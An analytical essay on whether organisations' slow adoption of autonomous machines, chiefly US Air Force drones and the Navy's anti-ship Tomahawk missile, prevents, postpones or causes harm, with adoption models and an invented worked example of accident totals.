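# Institutional resistance to autonomy as an accidental safety mechanism

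## How slow adoption could make autonomy safer, and how to tell

Organisations often take years, sometimes decades, to hand work over to autonomous machines. Pilots defend their jobs, purchasing offices follow long procedures, and commanders avoid equipment they do not trust. Few of these people are trying to protect anyone from immature technology, but institutional resistance may still act as an accidental safety mechanism, because a machine that is not in service cannot crash, hit the wrong target or lose a client's money.

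The main reason to think slow adoption could make autonomy safer is that the early use of a technology tends to be the most dangerous. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues in Texas National Security Review's interview *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) that people usually work out how to use a technology safely, but that responsible use is much harder at the start, when few of them know what they are doing. An organisation that joins late may miss the worst of that period. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Acemoglu and Lensman modelled a society that learns about a technology's risks over time, and found that the best path of adoption is gradual. Slow adoption also leaves time for safety research and for rules that take years to write, as Koh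 and Sanguanmoo point out in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026).

Slow adoption also keeps the old method in use, and that method has accidents of its own. Horowitz thinks that people debating military AI too rarely ask, "What was doing the job before, and how good was it?" The American military has adopted much simpler equipment both too quickly and too slowly. Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, recalls in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, that the hurried introduction of the M-16 rifle in Vietnam left marines with a weapon prone to failure. In Iraq and Afghanistan, hundreds of soldiers and marines died because mine-resistant vehicles were delayed by several years.

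### The terms

Autonomy is a machine's ability to choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one, and it comes in degrees. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) distinguishes three kinds of system: automatic devices, such as an explosive on a tripwire; automated systems, which run through several pre-programmed steps; and autonomous systems, which have some latitude in how they pursue a goal. Experts disagree on where the borders lie. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many-step tasks using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a company's software, and it belongs at the autonomous end.

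Adoption is an organisation's decision to use a technology and the start of its use. Diffusion is the technology's spread through organisations, including the changes in work and rules that its use requires, and it can lag far behind adoption. From 2014 the US Army experimented with pairing its Apache attack helicopters with a surveillance drone called the Shadow. The Army adopted the pairing, but it never properly diffused. The drone took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather that the helicopters could handle, and Steckler reports that units began leaving it behind when they deployed to combat.

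Institutional resistance is an organisation's slowness or refusal to adopt autonomous systems because of its culture, interests, procedures or distrust, whether or not safety is the motive. Delays do not count as resistance if the machine does not yet work or the country lacks the factories to build it. Competitive pressure, the disadvantage an organisation faces when rivals or enemies adopt first, encourages faster adoption.

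### Where resistance comes from

Five sources recur, and each has a simple illustration.

- Professional identity: staff from personnel specialists to pilots may see AI as a threat to their role, according to CNAS's *Institutional Roadblocks to the Defense Department's Adoption of AI* (2020), a brief from a Washington think tank.
- Budgets: in 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, then head of the US Army's aviation centre, argued against buying more drones because "you start taking away from manned platforms".
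- Procedure: the US Army began work on a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in 2025.
- Liability: Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites a finding that patenting on implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability law.
- Distrust: in 2024, during fighting between the US Navy and Yemen's Houthi forces, a warship's captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

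In practice, the motives for resistance are mixed. A 2019 RAND study that CNAS quotes found a general dislike of change in the Pentagon, along with fear among staff of losing their value to the organisation and a lack of trust in the technology.

Distrust is the hardest of the five to judge, because it may be well founded. Algorithm aversion means trusting a system less than its accuracy deserves, and automation bias means trusting it more. Horowitz describes a study with Lauren Kahn in which people who knew nothing about AI tended towards aversion, people who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and people who knew more judged the systems more accurately. If organisations behave the same way, their distrust may become overconfidence before it becomes good judgement, and the riskiest moment would then come just after the resistance ends.

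Unlike any of the five, operational testing is a safeguard by design. Typical users try a weapon in realistic conditions before the military fields it widely. American law requires these trials, which delay fielding because it takes time to find out whether a weapon works. Steckler, who wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, would modernise testing and human authority over the use of force instead of removing them.

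An accidental safeguard, by contrast, is a practice that lowers risk but exists for another reason. A budget fight may keep an unreliable drone out of service, but it would have kept out a reliable one just as well. Unlike a test, which ends when the drone passes, the fight reveals nothing about the drone and ends when one side wins or more money arrives. The warship captain is a mixed case because the worry was about performance in combat, but no rule required the delay.

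### What sets the speed of adoption

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, is a general account of why some organisations move sooner than others. It holds that the money and organisational change a military innovation requires together set how fast it spreads. The financial requirement depends on what each unit costs and whether the technology has commercial uses that bring the price down and spread the knowledge. The organisational requirement depends on how far the innovation disrupts what the organisation sees as its main task, or the standing of its elites. Fighter pilots are the standard example of such an elite in an air force, and Horowitz describes the US Air Force as relatively hesitant about drones.

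Having plenty of one does not make up for being short of the other. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals had built their careers on battleships and saw the carrier mostly as a base for spotter planes. Japan and the United States were less committed to the battleship and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed, because running the ship, its aircraft and its escorts together is very hard to learn.

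In this theory, resistance rises with cost and with disruption to careers and routines, not with danger, and some dangerous tools disrupt very little. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began by using AI to analyse drone footage, threatened no high-status occupation, and Horowitz judged in 2018 that it would be easier to put into practice than systems that reshape a whole force. That judgement has held up. An official cited by Steckler said that computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's language model Claude raised it to 5,000. Choosing targets in a war is a high-risk task. This is a serious problem for the idea of an accidental safeguard, because resistance that depends on status will often be absent where a mistake would do the most harm.

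The theory has weak points. Horowitz says it concerns major military innovations and needs adapting before it fits AI. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, object that the book measures the flexibility of terrorist groups by their age, and argue that size would be the better measure. The objection matters for other organisations too, because without an independent measure of flexibility, an observer can call any late adopter inflexible and then use that inflexibility to explain why it adopted late.

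Jon Lindsay attributes slow adoption more to the task than to the organisation's elites. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that military automation depends on institutions, the shared "rules of the game" that let people act together. AI makes prediction easier, in the broad sense of filling in missing information. But a decision also needs good data and a judgement about which outcomes are worth having. Institutions supply both through common standards, settled procedures and agreed goals. These are common in commerce but scarce in war, because enemies deceive, conditions change and people on the same side disagree about aims. Lindsay therefore expects automation to succeed in the most bureaucratic parts of military life, such as logistics, personnel and medicine, and to disappoint where data are poor and goals are disputed.

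If Lindsay is right, the paperwork that slows an organisation down also creates the records and agreed rules that a machine needs to work well. An organisation that scraps its procedures to adopt AI faster may therefore lose what it needs to use AI safely. Lindsay was writing about systems that mostly predict or generate. AI agents can attempt more because they carry out whole tasks, but someone still has to decide beforehand what the task is for. The view that AI will spread slowly through ordinary organisations rests on similar reasoning.

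Some systems offer hardly any chance to learn. Lindsay returns to David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for an automated shield against ballistic missiles. Parnas argued in 1985 that military software becomes reliable only through repairs in the field, such as those made by programmers who flew out to Navy ships by helicopter. A missile shield would have to work the first time, without such repairs, in a war that would last 30 to 90 minutes and that nobody could rehearse under realistic conditions.

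### Prevented, postponed and caused harm

Delaying adoption can prevent accidents, postpone them, or cause harm because the old method goes on injuring people in the meantime. Which effect dominates depends largely on how the new system becomes safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish learning by doing, which comes from scaling a technology up, from learning by waiting, which comes with the passage of time. Here, "learning by use" means an improvement in safety that comes only from operating a system.

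An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose an old method causes 5 accidents a year. A new machine causes 8 a year at first, and its rate halves every two years. An organisation that adopts the machine now will have 8, 8, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 accidents over ten years, a total of 31. If it keeps the old method for those ten years, it will have 50.

Suppose instead that the organisation waits four years and has 20 accidents with the old method in that time. If the machine improves with time alone, perhaps because laboratories keep working on it, the organisation gets one that by then causes 2 accidents a year, and the ten-year total is 27. If the machine improves only with use, the organisation gets the same machine it turned down four years earlier. The two years of 8 accidents then come in years five and six, and the total is 48.

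The totals change again if nobody does the task during the wait. If the machine improves with time, the total is 7, so the wait prevented 24 accidents, though the organisation also went without the benefits of the task. If the machine improves only with use, the total is 28 rather than 31, but only because the wait delayed 3 accidents until years eleven to fourteen, after the count stops.

| Invented example | Years 1–4 | Years 5–10 | Ten-year total |
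|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 24 | 7 | 31 |
| Wait with the old method; time improves the machine | 20 | 7 | 27 |
| Wait with the old method; only use improves it | 20 | 28 | 48 |
| Task not done while waiting; time improves the machine | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Task not done while waiting; only use improves it | 0 | 28 | 28 |

The old method's safety record matters almost as much as how the machine improves. With these figures, if the machine improves with time, waiting four years lowers the ten-year accident total as long as the old method causes fewer than 6 accidents a year. If the machine improves only with use, that limit drops to 0.75 a year, and even then the benefit of waiting disappears when accidents are counted over a longer period.

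Gans models the same divide algebraically. A technology brings a benefit *b* per unit of use and, if it turns out to be harmful, a damage *d* that is larger than *b*. A planner thinks that harm has probability *μ* and can discover it only by using the technology; one period of full use reveals whether it is harmful. If the planner can then withdraw a harmful technology, full adoption is worth *b* − *μd* in the first period plus *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b* in the next, where *δ* is the weight on the future. With a benefit of 1, a damage of 3 and a weight of 0.9, a planner who could learn nothing would adopt only if the chance of harm were below one third. A planner who learns by using the technology should accept a chance of up to about 49 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman favour slower adoption in large part because in their model learning comes from the passage of time rather than from use, which Gans calls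 "lab learning".

How much to adopt at first depends heavily on whether adoption can be reversed. If it can't, the value of learning in Gans's model is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the share adopted at the start. Partial adoption is then often best, because the planner learns nothing without some adoption and can't act on the lesson after full adoption. With the figures above and a 30 percent chance of harm, the planner should begin at about 59 percent, compared with 100 percent if withdrawal is possible. Real organisations may be closer to the irreversible case than they think, since the inertia that delays adoption can also delay withdrawal. The US Army continued its Apache and Shadow programme until 2025, long after crews had stopped finding it useful.

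Institutional resistance also differs from these models because the planner slows down on purpose and in response to evidence. The ideal brake in Koh and Sanguanmoo is a cap on growth that changes as news arrives, and a budget fight does not respond to news in that way. Their proof does imply that society is no worse off if a firm grows more slowly than the cap. But they assume that the firm gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than society does, so when even this firm holds back, there is probably a good reason. An officer whose career depends on the old equipment has the opposite bias, so that officer's caution is much weaker evidence of danger.

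### What to ask of each case

The example used assumed figures, but a real case needs real ones. The most important unknown is where the learning came from. Improvement that seems to come with time often comes from other organisations' use, so a late adopter gets a safer machine because earlier adopters had the accidents. The late adopter has avoided harm, but if every organisation had waited, nobody would have learned what those accidents revealed.

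The next step is to estimate the deaths, injuries and financial losses that the old method caused during the years of delay. If nobody was doing the task, those losses may be close to zero, and waiting looks far better than it does where people were dying at a steady rate.

It also matters why the resistance ended. It may have ended because evidence showed that the machine had become safe. But a fall in price, a change of leadership or an enemy's success can also end it, and then the date of adoption has little to do with how safe the machine is. Competitive pressure is the most likely cause of a rushed introduction after a long delay, before the necessary learning has been done.

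The last kind of evidence is the accident rate after adoption. If a late adopter's rate starts well below those of the first adopters, the delay may have prevented harm, but if it starts just as high, the delay only postponed the harm. Even good accident data can't show what would have happened if the same organisation had adopted sooner. The nearest substitute is a comparison with a similar rival that did, and where no such rival exists, the effect of the delay remains unknown.

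## The US Air Force and drones

According to the usual account, the US Air Force neglected drones for decades because the pilots who ran it did not want machines to replace them. The CIA, the wars that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and an impatient defence secretary then forced it to change.

That defence secretary was Robert Gates, who as director of the CIA in 1992 had failed to get the Air Force to share the cost of a pilotless aircraft. In 2008 Gates told officers at Maxwell Air Force Base in Alabama that getting more surveillance drones to Iraq and Afghanistan had been "like pulling teeth", because people were "stuck in old ways of doing business". In the speech, which HeraldNet covered in *Defense secretary scolds Air Force*, he also asked the service to rethink which missions needed a certified pilot. But Gates also said that the American armed forces had 5,000 drones,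 25 times as many as in 2001, which fits badly with his complaint.

Michael Wynne, who resigned as secretary of the Air Force that year under pressure from Gates, replied in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* (2008). Wynne conceded that the Air Force's leaders were "not eager" for drones in the early 1990s and that some senior officers had seemed to campaign against them. He thought Gates still saw the Air Force that way long after it had changed. By 2008 the Air Force had only about 100 Predators, the drone that commanders in Iraq were asking for. The Army had almost 1,000 of the smaller Shadow, and Wynne said that 600 of them were sitting in the United States because Army units took their drones home with them. Wynne had asked the Army for one example of the Air Force refusing a request for Predator coverage, and received none.

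Wynne was defending his own record, and commanders may stop asking for what they don't expect to get. Still, a shortage of drones at the front does not by itself show that the Air Force was resisting them, because it may have had too few aircraft and crews.

### The secret drones of the 1960s

The historical record poses a more serious challenge to the usual story of Air Force resistance. *Air Force UAVs* (Ehrhard, 2010) shows that the service flew drones in large numbers from the 1960s, and that few people knew because the National Reconnaissance Office, a spy-satellite agency whose name was secret until 1992, paid for them. Ehrhard, a retired Air Force colonel, was advising the service's chief of staff when the study appeared, and the study's publisher was founded by the Air Force Association. The study clears the Air Force of almost all blame, so it deserves some suspicion, but most of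 its evidence about the early decades is hard to dismiss.

The most important of these drones was the Lightning Bug, a jet-powered practice target that engineers had fitted with a camera. They developed it after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960 and put its pilot on trial, because a drone had no pilot to capture. A transport aircraft carried the Lightning Bug under its wing and released it, and the drone followed a pre-programmed route of up to 1,300 miles. At the end it opened a parachute, and in later years a helicopter caught it in midair. Technicians then developed the film. Each mission directly involved almost 30 people.

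The drone met institutional resistance at the start. When officers looked for a part of the Air Force to operate the first version in 1962, the head of Tactical Air Command, which ran the fighters, "wanted no part of unmanned aircraft". Several offices in Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, also declined before that command's director of operations accepted the drone on the spot. One refusal could not stop the project because more than one part of the Air Force could operate the drone.

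Early operations went badly. The first seven missions over China in 1964 brought back two reels of film and lost several aircraft, and Strategic Air Command sent its senior maintenance officer to fix the programme or close it. When crews began catching drones by helicopter, they lost 40 percent of them during recovery. By 1972 they were recovering more than 98 percent. This is a nearly pure case of learning by use, since the improvement came from years of flying. Because the aircraft were unmanned, failures meant losing money and film rather than lives.

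In 1966 a much faster drone, the D-21, rolled into its launch aircraft during a launch at three times the speed of sound. Both crew members ejected, but one drowned.

By the end of the Vietnam War, the Lightning Bug drone and its variants had flown more than 3,400 combat sorties. The manufacturer built over 1,000, of which 200 were lost in combat. During the bombing of Hanoi in December 1972, when cloud kept most crewed reconnaissance aircraft away, Strategic Air Command flew 77 drone sorties at the peak of the attack, compared with 12 by the crewed RF-4C. Some drones flew as bait. In 1966 one drew an anti-aircraft missile and transmitted the missile's guidance and fuse signals until it exploded, which gave engineers the data they needed to build jammers.

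Ehrhard warns against counting the pilots these flights saved. The Air Force would not have sent crewed aircraft to most of the places where the drones went, so the gain was mainly in information. Crewed aircraft still flew most of the reconnaissance in 1972, with 3,853 tactical sorties, and many of their crews were killed or captured. The benefit to crews is easier to see over the Sea of Japan, where North Korea had shot down a crewed surveillance plane and killed all 31 Americans aboard. A drone took over the mission in 1970.

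### Why the drones disappeared

In 1979 the Air Force disbanded its drone group, and it operated no drones for most of the next two decades. Ehrhard looked for cases of obstruction by pilots and found none "of any consequence", though this is the period in which one would expect to find them.

Navigation was a large part of the problem. The Lightning Bug's position error grew by about 3 percent of the distance it flew, so it could be 6 miles off course after 200 miles and 9 miles off after another 100 miles of photography. At low altitude, the camera had to pass within a mile of the target, and often closer. The drones photographed fewer than half of their planned targets in Vietnam before the 1973 ceasefire, mainly because of navigation errors. Cheap and accurate positioning arrived only with GPS satellites in the early 1990s.

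Drones would have been even harder to use in Europe, where the Air Force expected Soviet jamming, Soviet fighters and constant cloud. The slow aircraft that launched and caught the drones would have been easy targets there. Fighter commanders wanted a new version that could take photographs, jam radar or drop bombs. They calculated that a unit able to fly 18 jamming sorties a day would cost $35.3 million a year to run. A wing of 72 F-4 fighters cost $25 million a year and a wing of 72 A-10 attack aircraft $16 million, and either wing could fly hundreds of sorties a day. Crews needed 24 hours to prepare a drone for its next flight, compared with three hours for an A-10.

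Other machines also did the drones' work better. Satellites took over much of the photography and, unlike drones, could pass over a country without breaking international law. The U-2, an older piloted aircraft, could carry heavier sensors and had a better safety record than planners expected of a drone. Stealth aircraft and cruise missiles took over the attacks on defended targets. Drones also faced obstacles from outside the Air Force. Belgian and German air traffic controllers doubted that they could let a pilotless aircraft fly regularly near airliners, and the SALT II arms treaty would have counted an armed drone as a nuclear cruise missile.

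Tactical Air Command, whose leader had once rejected drones, spent a decade trying to take control of them from the bomber generals and succeeded in 1976. It then protested when Air Force headquarters cut them, which would be odd if its officers feared that drones would replace pilots. The cancellation in the late 1970s looks like a reasonable judgement about a poor product. Crewed aircraft were also improving, so giving up the drones did not mean continuing to lose crews as before.

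### How much was resistance

Ehrhard's case weakens as it approaches the 1990s, and some of the evidence against it is in the study itself. During the 1980s the Air Force and the intelligence agencies developed a huge stealthy drone, the Advanced Airborne Reconnaissance System, to follow Soviet mobile missiles. It was meant to fly without moment-to-moment human control, which reportedly made Air Force officials so uneasy that they insisted on a pilot in the prototype and a removable two-seat cockpit in the final design. Each drone would have cost more than $1 billion, which was reason enough to cancel the program, and the intelligence agencies did so in December 1992. But the B-2 bomber and the costly communications satellite that the drone was meant to work with both survived the end of the Cold War, because they had powerful supporters inside the Air Force and the drone did not.

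Lieutenant Colonel Spinetta's *The Glass Ceiling for Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2013) disputes another of Ehrhard's claims, that bomber pilots, including General Curtis LeMay, loyally developed the ballistic missiles that threatened their own profession. In Spinetta's account, LeMay put missiles last among Strategic Air Command's funding priorities and asked in 1955 for cuts to missile programmes to pay for bombers. LeMay also said that missiles would become reliable only after "long and bitter experience in the field". He was right that weapons improve through use, but missiles could not gain that experience without the money he wanted to withhold. The Air Force got its missiles because General Thomas White, who had spent much of his career as an attaché, overruled LeMay.

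A third officer, Grant (2020), reached a conclusion between those of the other two. *Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015* compared ten drone programmes in the Air Force and Navy and found that the services adopted a drone when it met a military need and had steady funding. Culture made adoption more or less likely but did not determine it.

On this evidence, institutional resistance explains very little of the delay before 1990. Resistance explains more of the delay between 1992, when the Air Force turned down Gates, and 1995, when it changed its mind. The Predator arrived half a century after the head of the Army Air Forces said, in 1944, that machines could save lives by doing the work of bomber crews, and most of that delay was a wait for GPS, satellite links and small computers.

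### The Predator from Bosnia to Afghanistan

The Predator came from outside the Air Force. Abraham Karem, an Israeli engineer, designed its ancestor, Amber, for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in the 1980s. By 1988 Amber could stay in the air for almost 40 hours, but Congress froze drone budgets and no service fought to save it. Karem's firm was failing, and a larger company bought its designs and kept developing them. When war broke out in the former Yugoslavia, civilian officials in the Pentagon and officers on the Joint Staff wanted constant video of the ground, and they ordered an improved version with almost no input from the services. This version, the Predator, first flew in July 1994 and was over the Balkans a year later. According to Ehrhard, the services would never have built it if the decision had been left to them.

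Both the Air Force and the Navy declined to run that first Predator deployment, so an Army-led unit ran it. Then General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff, pushed as hard as he could to get the aircraft. He saw that the Predator would enter service anyway and that the Army would most likely own it. The Army was also crashing its Hunter drones at an alarming rate. "If the Army took Predator, they would just screw it up," Fogleman said. The Air Force took over the Predator in 1996.

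So pressure from a rival service, rather than an enemy, ended the resistance, and evidence of the aircraft's safety played no part. The Air Force took charge of what Ehrhard calls an undeveloped prototype. The Army-led unit had lost two Predators in its first five months, possibly to ground fire, and ice on the wings was a persistent problem. Pentagon testers found the aircraft's reliability, manuals and pilot training deficient, and they had not examined how well it could survive an attack.

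The 17 years without a drone group had also done damage. The first commander of the Air Force's Predator squadron recalled that its members had to "start from scratch" and build everything themselves, from the parts bins in the maintenance hangar to the plans for test flights. Navigation and satellite links had improved in the meantime, but the Air Force had lost much of what its crews had learned over Vietnam. An organisation that stops using a technology can therefore be a beginner again when it returns, even if the machines have improved. A simple invented example that assumes learning by use never fades would miss this loss.

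By 2000 the Predator had flown more than 6,600 combat hours, all unarmed. Fogleman and others had considered arming it, and in *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, a Hoover Institution podcast, Schneider and Macdonald describe resistance to the idea within the services. Some of the hesitation came from a 1988 treaty with the Soviet Union, which banned medium-range ground-launched cruise missiles in words that also covered many armed drones. Lawyers and negotiators took the problem seriously. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who later led the Pentagon's Project Maven, says in the podcast that the service was slow at first but that part of the reluctance was "just because the technology was not ready yet".

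After 11 September 2001 James Roche, then secretary of the Air Force, cut through the remaining paperwork, and Predators went to war armed with Hellfire missiles, which the Army had developed for helicopters to use against tanks. Within a few years the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, were central to the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Shanahan, then a one-star general, remembers "everyday pressure" from Gates for more of them. Grant links the fleet's faster expansion to the dismissal of the Air Force's leaders in 2008, although Gates said he dismissed them over the service's handling of nuclear weapons.

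### The strain on the crews

The expansion needed thousands of people, and the Air Force had no career path for them. It filled the posts partly with pilots who had medical problems or had not volunteered, and other units often sent their weakest officers. General Norton Schwartz, who became chief of staff in 2008, admitted that personnel policy had turned the drone force into a "leper colony" and created a separate career for drone pilots in 2010. The new career did not fix the problem quickly. Over five years the share of drone officers promoted to major fell from 96 to 78 percent, while in other careers it stayed between 91 and 96. Commanding a wing, a large unit, leads to the rank of general. Spinetta counted 26 wings that fighter pilots could expect to command and only one that drone pilots could.

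In *Dark Horizon* (2015), Captain Byrnes surveyed 114 drone pilots and the sensor operators who work beside them. Nearly 70 percent of the pilots planned to leave. The three main causes were overwork, a culture that favoured traditional flying, and the feeling that crews could do nothing to improve their situation. About 200 young officers discovered in 2014 that the personnel office had extended their required service without telling them. In one squadron, a commander ranked officers using a spreadsheet that gave extra credit for having flown fighters.

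Byrnes had no comparison group of other pilots, and angry people may be more willing to answer a survey. The promotion figures, which come from other sources, suggest that the grievance was real. The survey can't show whether tired crews crashed more aircraft or made worse decisions about targets, but it does show one way earlier resistance can make a later rush more harmful. The Air Force got the aircraft quickly when the war required them, but experienced crews take years to train, and it had given its people few reasons to stay.

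### Who lands the aircraft

The Air Force's fight over drones was not really about autonomy. A pilot in a ground station flies the Predator through a radio or satellite link, so a service could buy hundreds of them and still be unwilling to let a machine fly itself. The Lightning Bug, which followed a stored route and was often out of contact, needed less human control than the Predator did 30 years later.

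That unwillingness was easiest to see in landing. The Air Force had its pilots land Predators by hand, watching through a camera and unable to feel the aircraft move. The Army, whose drone operators did not have to be pilots, bought automatic landing for its own version.

The Air Force had some reason for caution about autonomy when it took over the Predator. In 1996 DarkStar, a stealthy prototype designed to take off, fly and land by itself, crashed on its second flight. Its software had modeled the airflow under the wing near the ground incorrectly, and the repairs took more than two years. Condor, an experimental drone of the 1980s that also flew itself from take-off to landing, had done better. When its rudder jammed at full deflection, the software adjusted the other control surfaces and landed the aircraft safely. Two prototypes are weak evidence either way, but by the end of the 1990s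 the Air Force was taking over Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone that landed itself, which made it harder to argue that the service was waiting for the technology.

The Air Force could also point to the value of trained pilots. The Pentagon's programme manager, who was not an aviator, had insisted on them for Bosnia because the drone would share foreign airspace with other aircraft, and Ehrhard credits them with very high reliability. The Army's Hunter crashes seemed to confirm their value. But this is evidence that trained pilots do better than untrained operators, which doesn't show whether they land better than a computer.

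The Air Force probably lost some drones because its pilots kept landing every flight by hand, a difficult task, after a machine could do it. Comparing the Air Force's total losses with the Army's would not show how many. The Air Force started with a prototype and lost aircraft to ice and possibly to enemy fire, while the Army bought a later model that benefited from those years. A lower Army crash rate would therefore reflect both automatic landing and the improved model. The fair measure is landing accidents per thousand landings, on similar aircraft in similar weather. In any case, the harm was mainly financial, since an aircraft with no one aboard seldom kills anyone when it misses a runway.

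Resistance to automation continued after the wars had made drones ordinary. In the early 2010s Brandon Magnuson, a drone pilot and programmer, wrote software that calculated when to turn towards a target, so that the pilot could follow a coloured signal instead of working with spreadsheets. Curt Wilson, another pilot, proposed a system that would let one person fly more than one aircraft. According to Byrnes, who worked on these projects, their superiors objected that nobody had a plan for maintaining the software if its author left, and some leaders feared that the work would no longer count as flying.

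Magnuson answered the maintenance worry, which was a sensible safety concern, by finding a company to take over the work. The worry about flying had nothing to do with safety but still helped to stop the projects, which might have eased the overwork that was driving crews out. One tool that leaders sidelined paired the sensors of different aircraft to reduce civilian casualties. It never got a proper trial, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

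### Civilian deaths

Slow adoption may have spared civilians from drone strikes, which would be its most important benefit. Whether it did depends on what would have happened without the drones, which differed from place to place.

Armed drones let the United States carry out strikes in the tribal areas of Pakistan that it had no other acceptable way of carrying out. Leon Panetta, director of the CIA from 2009 to 2011, told Schneider and Macdonald that Pakistan objected to fighter planes and ground troops there. Without armed drones, many of those strikes would probably not have happened, and the civilians who died in them would not have died that way. This resembles the case where waiting looks best, in which nobody does the task while an organisation waits.

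But the delay came before 2001, when there was no such campaign to hold back. Resistance to arming the Predator gave way almost as soon as the government wanted to use it. The delay did not make the first strikes more careful either. Panetta calls the effort "pretty rudimentary at the beginning" and says the CIA later built a sophisticated operations centre to run it. If this made the strikes more precise, the learning started with the strikes, and the years of reluctance only postponed the most dangerous period.

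Crewed aircraft were already dropping bombs in Afghanistan and Iraq, so armed drones should be compared with them. A drone can watch a house for hours before anyone fires, and the Hellfire missile is smaller than most bombs. Schneider and Macdonald believe that drones, together with other precise weapons, helped to reduce civilian casualties. If so, more civilians would have died if armed drones had been kept out of those wars. However, leaders may also be more willing to order strikes that put no pilot at risk, which could mean fewer deaths per strike but more deaths overall. The podcast gives no figures that would separate these effects.

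Delay may have done a different kind of harm. Shanahan mentions a strike on Osama bin Laden before the 2001 attacks that "could have happened, but didn't happen". Nobody can know whether an armed Predator would have killed bin Laden, or whether his death would have stopped the attacks. It is equally uncertain whether reluctance saved civilians. The evidence suggests that reluctance more likely postponed harm than prevented it, because the reluctance ended when it would have begun to matter.

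### Uncrewed wingmen

Once the pressure from Gates was gone, the Air Force began to cut back on drones. In 2012 it ended the programme for the Reaper's successor, reduced its planned purchases of Reapers from 48 a year to 24, and announced that it would retire part of its Global Hawk fleet, including aircraft still on the production line. Its first priority was the F-35, a piloted fighter. The cuts were partly practical, since budgets were shrinking and the Reaper would have been an easy target for a strong enemy. Spinetta saw them as an attempt to make the F-35 programme too big to cancel.

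The Air Force now plans to fly jet-powered drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, alongside crewed fighters to carry extra sensors or weapons. The drones do much of their own flying, and a pilot in a nearby fighter gives them tasks. This makes them autonomous in a way the Predator never was, whether or not their weapons are eventually allowed to choose their own targets.

The Air Force has considered pairing drones with fighters since at least 1989, when it wanted five squadrons of reconnaissance fighters with 20 drones in each. In the 2008 interview with Air & Space Forces Magazine, Wynne described two F-22 fighters leading four fast drones, perhaps converted F-16s, that would carry their weapons. Both the software and the politics have changed since then. The Predator moved the pilot from the aircraft to a trailer in Nevada, whereas a drone wingman leaves the fighter pilot in the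 cockpit and puts more aircraft under that pilot's command. Horowitz's theory would therefore predict less resistance to drone wingmen, whatever their dangers. Byrnes complained in 2015 that nobody will learn what machines can do alone if they exist only to support a pilot.

These aircraft had their first live-fire test in July 2026. Such a test can show that a drone releases a weapon safely and that the weapon works, but establishing an accident rate takes thousands of hours of ordinary flying. Those hours will be riskier than the Lightning Bug's because a drone wingman flies close to people, as the D-21 did in 1966, while a Lightning Bug that malfunctioned usually crashed alone.

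## Missiles that choose their own targets: attack weapons refused, air defences accepted

A Predator's crew decides what to fire at, but since the early 1980s the American armed forces have also had missiles that can choose a target without a person's approval. They dropped or restricted the ones built for attack, but came to depend on the ones that protect troops and ships from incoming missiles. The defensive weapons have shot down friendly aircraft, which suggests but does not prove that refusing the attack weapons prevented similar accidents.

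How autonomous a weapon is depends largely on how much control people keep over it. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, describe a person as "in the loop" if the weapon waits for approval before firing, "on the loop" if it fires unless the person stops it, and "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a person in the loop, though officials often think it does.

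### The Tomahawk anti-ship missile

The US Navy's Tomahawk anti-ship missile entered service in 1982. It was designed to sink Soviet ships up to 250 nautical miles away, far beyond the range of any sensor on the ship that fired it. The crew aimed at a position that satellites, patrol aircraft or direction-finders had reported, usually less than an hour earlier. The missile flew slower than sound and took about another half hour to arrive. By then a target moving at 30 knots could be up to 45 miles from the reported position.

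The missile flew a search pattern, using a receiver to detect the kind of radar its target carried. It then attacked without further approval. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre, who helped shape the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, calls it the first fully autonomous weapon to enter service (Scharre, 2018).

The Soviet Navy had dealt with the same problem by using aircraft to find the target and send corrections to the missile in flight. American submarine doctrine ruled this out because it put stealth first, according to *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), an article drawing on the analyst Norman Friedman and published on the naval history site Naval Gazing. The doctrine therefore helped push the US Navy towards a missile that searched for its target on its own.

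In a simulation in the 1980s, 17 of 139 missiles hit the intended ship, 53 hit other enemy ships and 8 hit neutral ships, which was about one hit in ten. The Navy had wanted 90 percent of the missiles to hit the intended target. The missile's defenders replied that it was still useful, because Soviet captains would have to fear an attack at any moment from a ship they couldn't see.

Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who trained on the missile, told Scharre that it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". It could not reliably distinguish a warship from a merchant ship in its path, and McGrath thought that approval to launch was unlikely short of all-out war with the Soviet Union. He also worried about wasting missiles. A modern missile can cost more than a million dollars, a ship carries few of them, and one that finds no target is lost.

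The Navy retired the missile by 1994 and converted its stock to attack targets on land. The U.S. Naval Institute's history of the Tomahawk also attributes the missile's short life to the difficulty of identifying ships at such distances. The end of the Cold War had removed the enemy it was meant for. None of these accounts mentions rivalry with carrier pilots. The Navy rejected the missile mainly because it was risky and ineffective, and partly because of its cost.

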